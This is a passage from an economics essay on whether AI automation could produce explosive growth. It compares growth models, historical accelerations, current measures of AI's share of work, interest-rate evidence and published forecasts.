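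Binder designs a much lighter system, with panels made of thin plastic film that need to last only a year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Counting the factories that make the system and the time needed to build them, the fastest possible doubling time is about 16 days. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. It also covers only energy, and robots and chips have longer supply chains and could well double more slowly.

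### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical production to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through cameras and earpieces. They estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while the number of manual workers doubles as people who lose office jobs take up manual work. Together, these changes could raise physical output about tenfold. But that would also require much more material, energy and equipment, which better instructions can't fully supply.

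In the second stage, robots replace human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways:

- American manufacturing produces goods worth about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night and managing them better could shorten this to a year or less.
- A $100,000 robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as a typical labourer on $40,000 a year does $240,000 worth of work annually. It pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories quickly raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one year.

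Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots would at first double in about a year, although they write "a few years" in one appendix passage. Their estimate is close to Binder's but adds little independent support for it, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first of their two methods. Davidson and Hadshar give less weight to the second method, which starts from the payback time of a single robot. They describe the paper as a rough research note.

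Their estimate then lets technology improve with experience, which Binder's main estimate does not. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of cumulative production. If robots followed this pattern, their growth rate would double after every three doublings in their number. Starting from one doubling a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. If costs took five doublings to halve, they would fit into ten years.

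A minimum production time would prevent this singularity, and Davidson and Hadshar use living things to guess how long that minimum might be. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that in the third stage, when very small machines could build almost anything, the number of machines might also double in days or weeks. Animals show that complex things can copy themselves this quickly, but they don't show that machines capable of building a chip factory could do the same.

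The cost trends are also a weak guide so far into the future. Davidson and Hadshar extend them over a billionfold increase in robot production, and their most aggressive case ends with a doubling time of less than a second. They acknowledge that factories or other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

### How fast growth is and where it stops

Some of these limits slow the economy's growth, while others cap its size. Construction time slows every doubling but doesn't set a maximum size. Sunlight caps the size of a solar-powered economy but has little effect on growth until most of the good sites are in use. A fixed factor such as land can have either effect, depending on how easily other inputs can replace it.

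Solar panels covering the Earth could supply roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use now. If energy use grew in step with the economy, the economy could double about ten more times. It would reach that size in 12 years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year, or in 35 years at 0.20. After that, output could grow only if people got more value from each unit of energy or found energy beyond the Earth.

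Davidson and Hadshar similarly estimate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots, if the robots were as efficient as the human body. They expect energy to run short before materials do, because capable machines can consist mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, as the human body does.

Fast growth would soon bring the economy close to some of the other limits. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy would be five times its present size in less than three years, and oil would run out before then if production methods stayed the same. In about four years the economy would be ten times its present size, and copper would be close to becoming far more expensive to extract. The economy would therefore have to replace most of its oil and much of its copper within its first few doublings.

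## How sudden the acceleration is in calibrated models

Depending on the simulation, automation leads to a growth singularity in one year, in decades, or not at all. Economists calibrate these models by choosing numbers that match data where they can and using judgement for the rest. The results differ mainly because modellers disagree about how quickly automation happens, how much the remaining tasks hold growth back, and how fast machines improve.

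Charles Jones co-wrote two of the papers, and their results look very different. In the weak-links paper with Tonetti, growth can stay close to 2 percent for decades. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the other, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), in September 2026. That paper uses a similar task model and includes a scenario in which the American economy grows by 15 percent a year by 2030.

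The table compares these papers with the simulations of Davidson and colleagues and with Binder's study of an economy that has just automated all its work. Jones and Tonetti's growth rates are for output per person, and those of Korinek and colleagues are for total output.

| Model | What machines do, and when | Elasticity between tasks | Growth per year | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as in private business | A slowly growing share of tasks, from 2020 | 0.3 | 2.5% in 2075 | None, unless machines eventually do every task |
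| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as in the computer industry | A quickly growing share of tasks, from 2020 | 0.3 | About 6% in 2030 and 10% in 2040 | Before 2060, unless some tasks stay human |
| Davidson and colleagues | 15 percent of everything, at once | 1 | Passes 200% at the singularity date | After about 16 years |
| Davidson and colleagues | 20 percent of everything, at once | 1 | Same test | After about 9 years |
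| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5 percent of everything else, at once | 1 | Same test | After 6 years |
| Davidson and colleagues | Everything, at once | 1 | Same test | After 1 year |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI does or assists 4 percent of human work by 2030 | 0.5 | 2.4% in 2030 | Impossible in the model |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12 percent by 2030 | 0.5 | 5.4% in 2030 | Impossible in the model |
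| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30 percent by 2030 | 0.5 | 15.4% in 2030 | Impossible in the model |
| Binder | All work, at once | Zero (fixed proportions) | Energy output doubles in 4 to 5 years, then faster | None, because technology is constant |

### Decades of slow acceleration

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if machines keep improving as they have across private business, annual growth in output per person rises from 2 percent at the start to only 2.5 percent in 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant 2 percent growth, a gain equal to about six years of growth at that rate.

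In this case, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but the model's equations make the rise slow. Once the capital share has settled, the growth rate can increase each year by at most about 1 percent of itself, a limit equal to the rate of population growth. A growth rate of 2 percent could therefore rise to at most 2.02 percent the next year. At that pace, it would take about 160 years to reach 10 percent, and the simulated path is even slower.

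If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti point out that this explosion is slow for such strong feedback, with Φ at 2.06. They compare the simulation with a one-equation version, which is the simple growth equation introduced earlier in different symbols. It gives

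years until output is infinite = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × starting growth rate)

With a Φ of 2.06 and a starting growth rate of 4.2 percent, the singularity arrives in 22 to 23 years. In the full simulation, it takes nearly 40 years because machines first have to take over the weak links.

In the formula, the wait also depends heavily on the starting growth rate. At 2 percent, it would be 47 years instead of 22. The simulation assumes that growth jumped to 4.2 percent in 2020, when machines throughout the economy began to improve like computers. That didn't happen, so the result is better read as a singularity within 40 years of such a jump than as a prediction for 2060.

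### What a sudden start does

Davidson and colleagues find much earlier singularities. If machines do all software research and 5 percent of everything else, the singularity comes after six years. If they do 15 percent of everything, it comes after about 16 years, and if they do 20 percent, it comes after about 9. (The paper's text swaps these last two figures, but the note to its chart gives them correctly.) With full automation everywhere, the singularity comes after one year.

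These times run from the moment of automation, which happens all at once in the model, so they leave out the years firms would need to reach 20 or 100 percent automation. The model also has no bottlenecks, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, by contrast, machines take over tasks gradually, and the tasks left to people hold back output throughout.

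High investment rates shorten the wait further, because part of the feedback loop runs through purchases of chips and factories.

The date of the singularity depends on more than the strength of the feedback. Under the condition for a singularity given earlier, each doubling of the AI workforce leads to 1.51 further doublings when machines do 20 percent of everything, but only 1.33 when they do all software research and 5 percent of the rest. Yet the second economy reaches the singularity three years sooner, probably because software improves much faster than factories or chips, so a feedback loop that runs mainly through software takes less time to complete.

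Davidson and colleagues say a singularity has arrived when growth passes 200 percent a year. This is a reasonable test in their equations because, with Φ at 2.06, the formula above reaches infinity less than a year later. But a real economy might never grow that fast. Binder's main estimate of the fastest physical growth with present methods is about 80 percent a year, and software could raise that only by changing how people build power stations and steel mills.

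A short wait also requires fast growth from the beginning. For the one-equation version to reach infinity in six years with a Φ of 2.06, the economy would have to be growing at about 16 percent a year at the start. The early dates therefore depend on a large initial jump, either in the whole economy or in a part of it such as software. They give little indication of how long it would take to get from today's economy to that point.

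### What produces 15 percent growth by 2030

Korinek and colleagues model that earlier period. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ about 62 percent of American workers. Each scenario sets how much of this work AI could affect, how much of that portion people actually use AI for, and how much AI lowers the cost.

| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
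|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Fraction of AI use that replaces workers instead of assisting them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
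| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The three scenarios have no assigned probabilities. All start in mid-2026 with the same estimates that AI can affect 14 percent of human work and that people use it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. Reaching 30 percent by January 2030 means a twentyfold increase in three and a half years.

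Most of that increase comes late. The curves Korinek and colleagues use for the extreme scenario imply that the share of human work done with AI rises from about 17 to 30 percent in 2029 alone. Output is then growing at 15.4 percent a year, though it has averaged closer to 10 percent since mid-2026.

The surge would probably not last, because AI in this model can never do more than the 62 percent of human work that is cognitive. If the same curves continued, the share done with AI would rise by another 12 percentage points in 2030, 9 in 2031 and 5 in 2032. Growth would then depend on robots taking over physical work, which the model leaves out. This is one reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

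In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and total factor productivity is 13 percent higher. By the usual growth accounting, the extra capital contributes more to the gain in output than the higher productivity does.

The result therefore depends on how readily people supply that capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. If the stock rose by only 1 percent, output in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above its path without AI, instead of 32 percent. If unlimited capital were available at the old price, output would be 43 percent above that path.

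The middle assumption may be generous. In the extreme scenario, capital earns 8.3 percent a year after depreciation. At that return, the saving condition used earlier, with an aversion of 2 and impatience of 2 percent, implies that households would choose consumption growth of only about 3 percent a year. If they expected to get richer much faster than that, they would want a higher return to save so much. The authors acknowledge that their model doesn't connect returns to growth, and say that doing so could raise the return substantially.

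The model by Korinek and colleagues can't produce a singularity, because each scenario fixes the path of AI in advance. Research receives a share of output, so it grows when output does. The resulting ideas make people better at their work, but ideas do not improve AI or automate anything. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, though Korinek and colleagues say their estimates of this effect are probably a lower bound. If AI systems speed up their own development, that speed-up is already part of the scenario's inputs, so the model can't show whether it would continue.

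### Why two similar models disagree

Both of Charles Jones's papers treat tasks as poor substitutes, so both include weak links. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5 in one and 0.3 in the other, but this explains almost none of the difference between their results. In the extreme scenario, if workers could change jobs freely, the model's formulas give an output gain of about 43 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 42 percent with an elasticity of 0.3.

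The elasticity matters so little because, in this scenario, AI only slightly more than doubles productivity where people use it, while machines spread to many new tasks and the workers they replace move to others. A low elasticity limits growth most when some tasks improve without limit and the rest don't improve at all.

The pace of automation explains much more. In the extreme scenario, machines take over roughly 14 percent of the remaining human work during 2029. Jones and Tonetti's yearly rates are 1.7 percent for American business since 1950 and 4 percent for the computer industry, though the two measures differ because one weights tasks by wages and the other counts them. So the weak-links paper can be right about the past and the elasticity, and growth could still reach 15 percent if automation ran at eight times its historical pace in American business.

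Growth also depends on whether AI replaces workers or only assists them. In RAND's growth-model simulation of 2025 to 2045, annual growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher with AI agents, which can act on their own, than with AI that remains a tool. That effect is large but well short of explosive growth.

### Rebuilding today's economy

Growth can also start suddenly in a model because the model leaves out the time needed to build the right kinds of capital. Binder's fastest-growing economy makes mostly capital goods, but the American economy today makes far more consumer goods and services, and a hospital or a shopping centre can't be turned into a steel mill.

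Binder first considers a simple case in which investors build a separate automated economy inside the existing one. They add a fixed amount of capital to it each year, and it reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13 percent of national output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated economy soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

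A more detailed version of the model has 71 sectors and keeps people's consumption at today's level, while a planner decides what each sector should build. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start very small compared with what the new economy needs. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors to grow, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as a rough measure of the size of the whole economy.

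| Conditions | Energy output doubles after | Doubles again after a further |
|---|---|---|
| Plants used as today, everything above today's consumption reinvested | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Plants run day and night, everything above today's consumption reinvested | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Plants run day and night, half of output saved, half-year building delay | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

Even with full reinvestment and no building delays, energy output can't double within two years of full automation. With realistic delays and saving, Binder expects the first doubling to take four to five years.

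Raising the saving rate above about 70 percent does not make growth any faster, because the factories that make machinery cannot expand any more quickly. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for their parts saves a few months at most, because much of that capital is housing, which is little use for building factories, and people are still using most of the rest.

In the last row of the table, growth averages about 17 percent a year during the first doubling and 35 percent during the second. Technology in this model is constant, and the acceleration comes only from the economy's shift towards capital goods. Growth settles at a steady rate once that shift is complete, so an observer who took the acceleration for the beginning of a singularity would be mistaken.

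Binder's transition starts with all work already automated, and a planner who wants to grow as fast as possible directs it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead lets automation and investment develop together. GATE, which stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, works in a loop:

- Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software.
- Computing power used for training determines which tasks AI can do, while computing power used to run the trained systems determines how many digital workers are available for those tasks.
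- Automation raises output, and part of the additional output pays for the next round of investment.

Several features of the model prevent a sudden jump. Expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly costs more than expanding it slowly. Energy limits computing, and users can add a fixed factor such as land. They can also choose whether displaced workers all find other tasks or all leave the labour force. A real economy would probably fall between these two extremes.

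Epoch AI built GATE for comparing assumptions, so it has no single growth path or singularity date. In its basic version, a planner knows exactly how much computing power automation will need and can start building chips before they become useful. An optional setting makes that requirement uncertain, which Epoch AI expects to moderate investment and automation. GATE leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI. It is useful here mainly because it treats the speed of automation as a result of investment, whereas Davidson and colleagues and Korinek and colleagues choose it in advance.

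### How steady automation can end in sudden growth

Growth can accelerate even if the pace of automation stays constant. Automating 1 percent of all tasks removes 2 percent of people's work when they do half of all tasks, but half of their work when they do only 2 percent. Everyone who did that half can then move to the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's equations put numbers on this. If the capital share is stable, output per person grows by roughly

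fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year / (1 − s)

plus any improvement in people's own productivity. Suppose that people do 19 percent of tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's estimate for 2023, and that s is 0.3. Firms automate 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in the first year, which is about a third of one percent of all tasks. They then automate the same number of tasks every year until none are left.

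| Year | Tasks people still do | Fraction of these automated per year | Growth from automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 40 | 6.1% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 11% | 16% |
| 55 | 1.2% | 26% | 37% |
| 59 | 0 | – | – |

For forty years, the growth rate rises slowly enough that people could attribute the increase to luck or good policy. It then doubles within a decade, even though firms are automating no more tasks per year than before.

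The growth in the last rows is possible only if the number of machines can grow that fast. Growth in the earlier machine economy with constant technology would stop accelerating at about 15 percent a year.

The example also assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. If firms instead automated 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, growth from automation would stay at 2.4 percent and people would never run out of tasks. The growth rates in the two cases would be the same in the first year and would differ by only about half a percentage point after ten years.

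Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate a transition to full automation over 20 years. Growth rises to about 18 percent a year, roughly ten times its normal rate. At first, scarce labour limits output. Once automation passes a threshold, capital can replace labour, and output growth accelerates while wages collapse.

Jones and Tonetti find an even longer delay when machines improve as they do in private business. They compare three long-run cases, in which people keep 3 percent of tasks, a share that shrinks towards zero, or none. The cases end very differently, but their growth paths look the same for the first 75 years because firms in all three are still automating the easier tasks.

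## What history, current data and forecasts show

Growth paths with very different endings can look alike for decades, so a few years of recent data can't show which one the economy is on. A longer record is more useful because it includes earlier accelerations in growth. For most of history, a larger population produced more ideas, which supported a still larger population. Later, Britain's growth sped up when land stopped limiting it.

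### When more people meant more ideas

Before the nineteenth century, extra output mostly fed extra people. The economist Michael Kremer modelled the consequences in 1993. In his model, technology limits how many people the land can feed, and each person has a small chance of inventing something everyone can use. A population twice as large therefore makes twice as many inventions and can grow twice as fast. Kremer found that world population followed this pattern for most of history. Among societies that had no contact with each other, those that started with more people also improved their technology faster.

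In 2020, David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a similar curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. According to Davidson, output on this curve becomes infinite by 2047.

The date follows from the way growth sped up. In Roodman's data, world output first grew by more than 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BCE, roughly 7,000 years before 2047. It first grew by more than 0.3 percent in about 1400, roughly 650 years before 2047. Multiplying the growth rate by the number of years left gives about 200 percent in both cases, so the curve is approximately

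growth rate = 200 percent ÷ years left until 2047

This is the path with b = −0.5 in the simple growth equation. It gives growth of 1.4 percent in 1900, 3 percent in 1980 and 9.5 percent in 2026. Actual growth passed 3 percent soon after 1900, earlier than on this path, but is still about 3 percent. The world economy would have to be growing three times as fast to be on course for a singularity in 2047.

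This refutes the predicted date but is weaker evidence against the theory behind the curve. If growth accelerated because output raised population, the acceleration should have ended once richer people had fewer children, and it did. Erdil and Besiroglu add that, under this theory, long-run growth can't be much faster than the fastest population growth, about 3 percent a year. That also fits the record. Both tests are fairly weak, since economists already knew these facts when they built the theory.

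Land stayed fixed, so the feedback had to be strong enough to overcome that limit. Using a modern estimate of the returns to research, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates as long as the inputs that grow with output earn at least 68 percent of income. On that estimate, land could earn up to 32 percent of income without stopping the acceleration, though the estimate may not apply to ancient farmers.

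A bigger problem is the quality of the early data. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so the figures rest on guesses about population and living standards. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a dispute over how reliable the figures are and how well they fit a gradual acceleration, to which Roodman and the researcher Ben Garfinkel contributed. The data could also fit thousands of years of slow, steady growth followed by one jump around 1800. This matters because a gradual acceleration would be evidence for feedback between people and ideas, while a single jump could have had a more specific cause, such as new institutions or a new source of energy.

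Growth certainly sped up, whatever the shape of the curve. The economist Lant Pritchett showed this in 1997 without any ancient data, using the fact that people need a minimum income to stay alive. Growth of 2 percent a year multiplies incomes by about 20,000 over 500 years, so if incomes had grown that fast between 1370 and 1870, they would have been too low in 1370 for anyone to survive.

### When land stopped holding Britain back

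The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented acceleration. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses a 2025 study of it by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. (The essay uses "explosive" for Britain's growth in this period, which was far below 20 percent a year.)

From about 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly, while the amount of land stayed the same. In a farming economy, this would have made land scarcer, and rents would have soared. Instead, rents stayed almost flat, so production must have come to depend less on land. The essay attributes this to steam power, since coal from a small mine could replace firewood from a large forest, and a steam engine could replace horses that needed fields of oats.

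A fall in the importance of land can speed up growth even if technology improves no faster. When capital and labour both grow in step with output, as they roughly did in the pre-industrial economy, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by land's share of income. If technology improves by 0.4 percent a year, a fall in land's share from 40 to 20 percent raises growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The essay argues that the move away from land could by itself have produced Britain's acceleration in growth.

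Full automation would free production from its dependence on labour, much as coal freed it from its dependence on land, so coal is a real precedent for growth accelerating when production no longer relies on its scarcest input. The parallel is limited because people use labour for far more purposes than they ever used farmland, and some of these, such as healthcare, take up a larger share of their spending as they get richer. According to the essay, the labour share also hasn't fallen much in the 2020s. The American share is at a record low, but it peaked in 1960, long before modern AI.

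Britain's economy did not reach a singularity when land stopped limiting its growth. Labour became the scarce input, and income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. If full automation followed the same pattern, the growth rate would rise once, and the higher rate would last until energy, materials or construction time became the new limit.

Higher productivity doesn't always remove an existing bottleneck. The essay contrasts the Industrial Revolution, which reduced the importance of land, with the invention of farming, which raised productivity as much but left land as important as ever. AI could likewise make people much more productive while leaving the economy dependent on their labour.

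### How much work AI does in late 2026

Some of the fastest automation is in AI research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude, the company's AI model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

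Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, so the company's models were assessing their own contribution.

The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude leads a task but a supervisor takes a week to check the result, the supervisor is the bottleneck. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal evidence to examine the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right.

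Outside AI companies, a useful measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. However, the index measures what AI can do in a test, while growth depends on what firms use AI for. It also includes only work that people can do remotely.

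The wider economy has changed much less. American output grew by 2.4 percent in 2025, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Even a major technology may be hard to see in such figures. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) notes that the spread of broadband added only about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s.

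### Why ordinary growth fits both sides

The optimists' models also predict ordinary growth at this stage, because AI still does so little of the economy's work. Ordinary growth alongside such capable AI therefore doesn't prove the sceptics right.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all human work in mid-2026. Labour receives about 60 percent of income in their model, so this work accounts for about 0.8 percent of all costs. Under the weak-link formula with s = 0.5, making the AI-assisted work infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1 percent.

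Wider use of today's AI would raise growth more, but not explosively. Suppose every firm could use AI for 41.3 percent of its cognitive work, which is AI's success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and AI was infinitely productive in that work. If cognitive work accounts for a third of all costs and nobody changes jobs, output would rise by about 7 percent with an elasticity of substitution (s) of 0.3, and by about 16 percent with s = 0.5. Spread over ten years, even the larger gain would add only 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. This is only a rough illustration, because freelance projects may not be typical of cognitive work.

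The models that predict the fastest growth do so only with much more automation than this. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does 30 percent of useful tasks, and 30 percent a year when it does about 50 to 70 percent. An economy in which AI does 1.4 percent of the work doesn't test that prediction. If AI did a third of today's work and growth was still 3 percent, that would count against GATE.

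Davidson and colleagues' condition for runaway growth is also not yet met. Even if every AI company had reached Anthropic's 26 percent, and leading a task counted as doing it, software research would contribute only 0.26 to a total that must exceed one. But the total would pass one if machines also did about 15 percent of hardware research, because the estimated returns there are high. This version of the condition leaves out bottlenecks, so its threshold is probably too low.

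Past automation is also consistent with both views. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, machines took over most of the tasks of 1950 without any lasting acceleration in growth. Sceptics can expect AI to continue this pattern, while optimists can reply that past automation was slow and AI will be faster.

### Expected growth and interest rates

Financial markets provide a more indirect test. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases, borrowers must pay higher rates to attract savings. Rates were low in early 2023, so they concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI soon.

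The saving condition used earlier gives the same result. If impatience is 1 percent, aversion is 1 and growth is certain, then growth of 2 percent a year implies a return of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent implies a return of 16 percent. Long-term government bonds pay far less than 16 percent.

But investors may think explosive growth is possible without being sure of it, and this changes the result a great deal. A dollar from a bond is worth almost nothing to someone who has become a hundred times richer. Investors will therefore price the bond almost as if it paid out only in the ordinary future. If p is the chance that an explosion makes them that rich before the bond matures in T years, the extra interest they require is about

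−ln(1 − p) ÷ T

The table shows how many percentage points this adds to the rate.

| Chance of explosive growth before the bond matures | Added to the 10-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

Interest rates would make it easy to tell if investors were almost certain of an explosion, but not if they gave it a 20 percent chance within 30 years. The real rate on 30-year American government bonds was about 2.5 percent in 2025. The formula implies a 14 percent chance of an explosion if the rate would have been 2 percent without AI, and a 36 percent chance if it would have been 1 percent. Nobody can observe what the rate would have been without AI, and government debt or central bank policy could easily move it by that much.

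A different reply is that automation may not raise interest rates. Normally, firms that can replace workers with productive robots compete for money to buy them, which pushes rates up. In *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025), production also needs a third input whose supply barely responds to demand. When this input becomes scarce, it limits output and takes a growing share of income, so extra machines needn't earn a high return. Low rates would then be consistent with extensive automation, but probably not with explosive growth, because the scarce input would limit growth too.

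Saving also depends on who expects to benefit from AI. Workers who expect it to enrich the owners of capital and eliminate wages have good reason to save more now, which would push interest rates down. So interest rates are decent evidence that investors in 2025 weren't confident of an imminent growth explosion, but weak evidence about less certain expectations.

### What forecasters assume

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 of them. At the lower end, forecasts from Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and Goldman Sachs assume that people will keep doing most of the work. At the upper end, forecasts from Korinek and Suh and from Epoch AI's GATE model allow AI to take over most or all tasks.

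| Forecast | Effect on growth | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points a year | It affects 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 points a year | It affects 10 to 15 percent of output within two decades |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.7 to 1.3 points a year | Its effects resemble those of electricity or computers, or follow a revised version of Acemoglu's method |
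| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points a year | It could replace up to a quarter of current work, but not physical work |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Growth reaches 18 percent | It does everything within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | Growth reaches 30 percent by 2035 | It does most tasks within two decades |

Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Automating a task saves 27 percent of its labour cost, and labour makes up a little over half of total cost. Multiplying the 4.6 percent by the labour saving and by labour's share of cost gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over the decade.

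Several of the low forecasts share these inputs, so they provide less support than independent forecasts would. An International Monetary Fund forecast for Europe uses almost the same three numbers, a European Central Bank forecast uses the same method, and Penn Wharton uses the same 23 percent. That figure comes from the 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, so it is a poor guide to AI agents that can complete whole freelance projects.

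The high forecasts should also be treated with caution. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, and thinks growth that fast will take longer.

According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), Cunningham's chart of forecasts shows two camps. Almost all economists expect an effect below 3 percent a year, while AI insiders expect much more. But the typical AI company employee may not belong to the second camp. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports on a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, which ended in February 2026. The median forecast was 2.5 percent annual growth in every group, including employees of AI companies. Typical official and private forecasts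 were 2 percent or lower.

The survey also asked what would happen if AI progressed very rapidly, surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the experts expected growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, with 55 percent of adults still in the labour force. Many experts therefore expect people to keep working for decades after AI has surpassed them at many tasks. Because this outcome is far from full automation, the survey doesn't show what the experts think would follow from full automation.

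Debate has done little to reduce disagreement about how likely very fast growth is. In a 2022 tournament described in *Asterisk*, 89 successful forecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5 percent among the forecasters and 25 percent among the AI experts. The two groups then exchanged arguments, with rewards for predicting each other's answers. Afterwards, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent, while the experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up study, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to state the other side's case to its satisfaction, but their views still didn't converge.

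The sceptic in the 2023 debate with Besiroglu, who wrote the article, thinks the arguments are weak. The same growth model can produce either a singularity or business as usual, depending on its assumptions, so people reasonably keep the beliefs they started with. This is a convincing explanation of why models haven't settled the disagreement, but it may become less convincing for disagreements about automation itself, where direct measurements are now accumulating quickly.

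### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas make an unusual case against explosive growth, because they accept much of what technologists say about AI. They think the explosion in capabilities has already begun, and that nothing in growth theory rules out growth above 10 percent. Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent for the next 10 to 15 years reflects doubts about whether five assumptions will all hold:

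- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of on things that need people or scarce materials.
- The output finds buyers, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 33 percent. But they aren't independent, because AI that could automate most of the economy could probably automate most research too.

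Some of the assumptions are also stronger than double-digit growth requires. The earlier machine economy grew by 15 percent a year with constant technology, so explosive technological progress isn't necessary. Cyberattacks would have to do great damage repeatedly to prevent such growth. In an economy growing at 15 percent, a single attack that destroyed a tenth of its productive capacity would set it back by only nine months. The first two assumptions matter most, and both concern how complete automation will be and how soon it will happen.

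Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about levels before growth rates. If people expect to be twice as rich in 15 years, they expect growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a good way to notice how extreme a forecast is, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong, since few people have reliable intuitions about how rich an automated economy could be.

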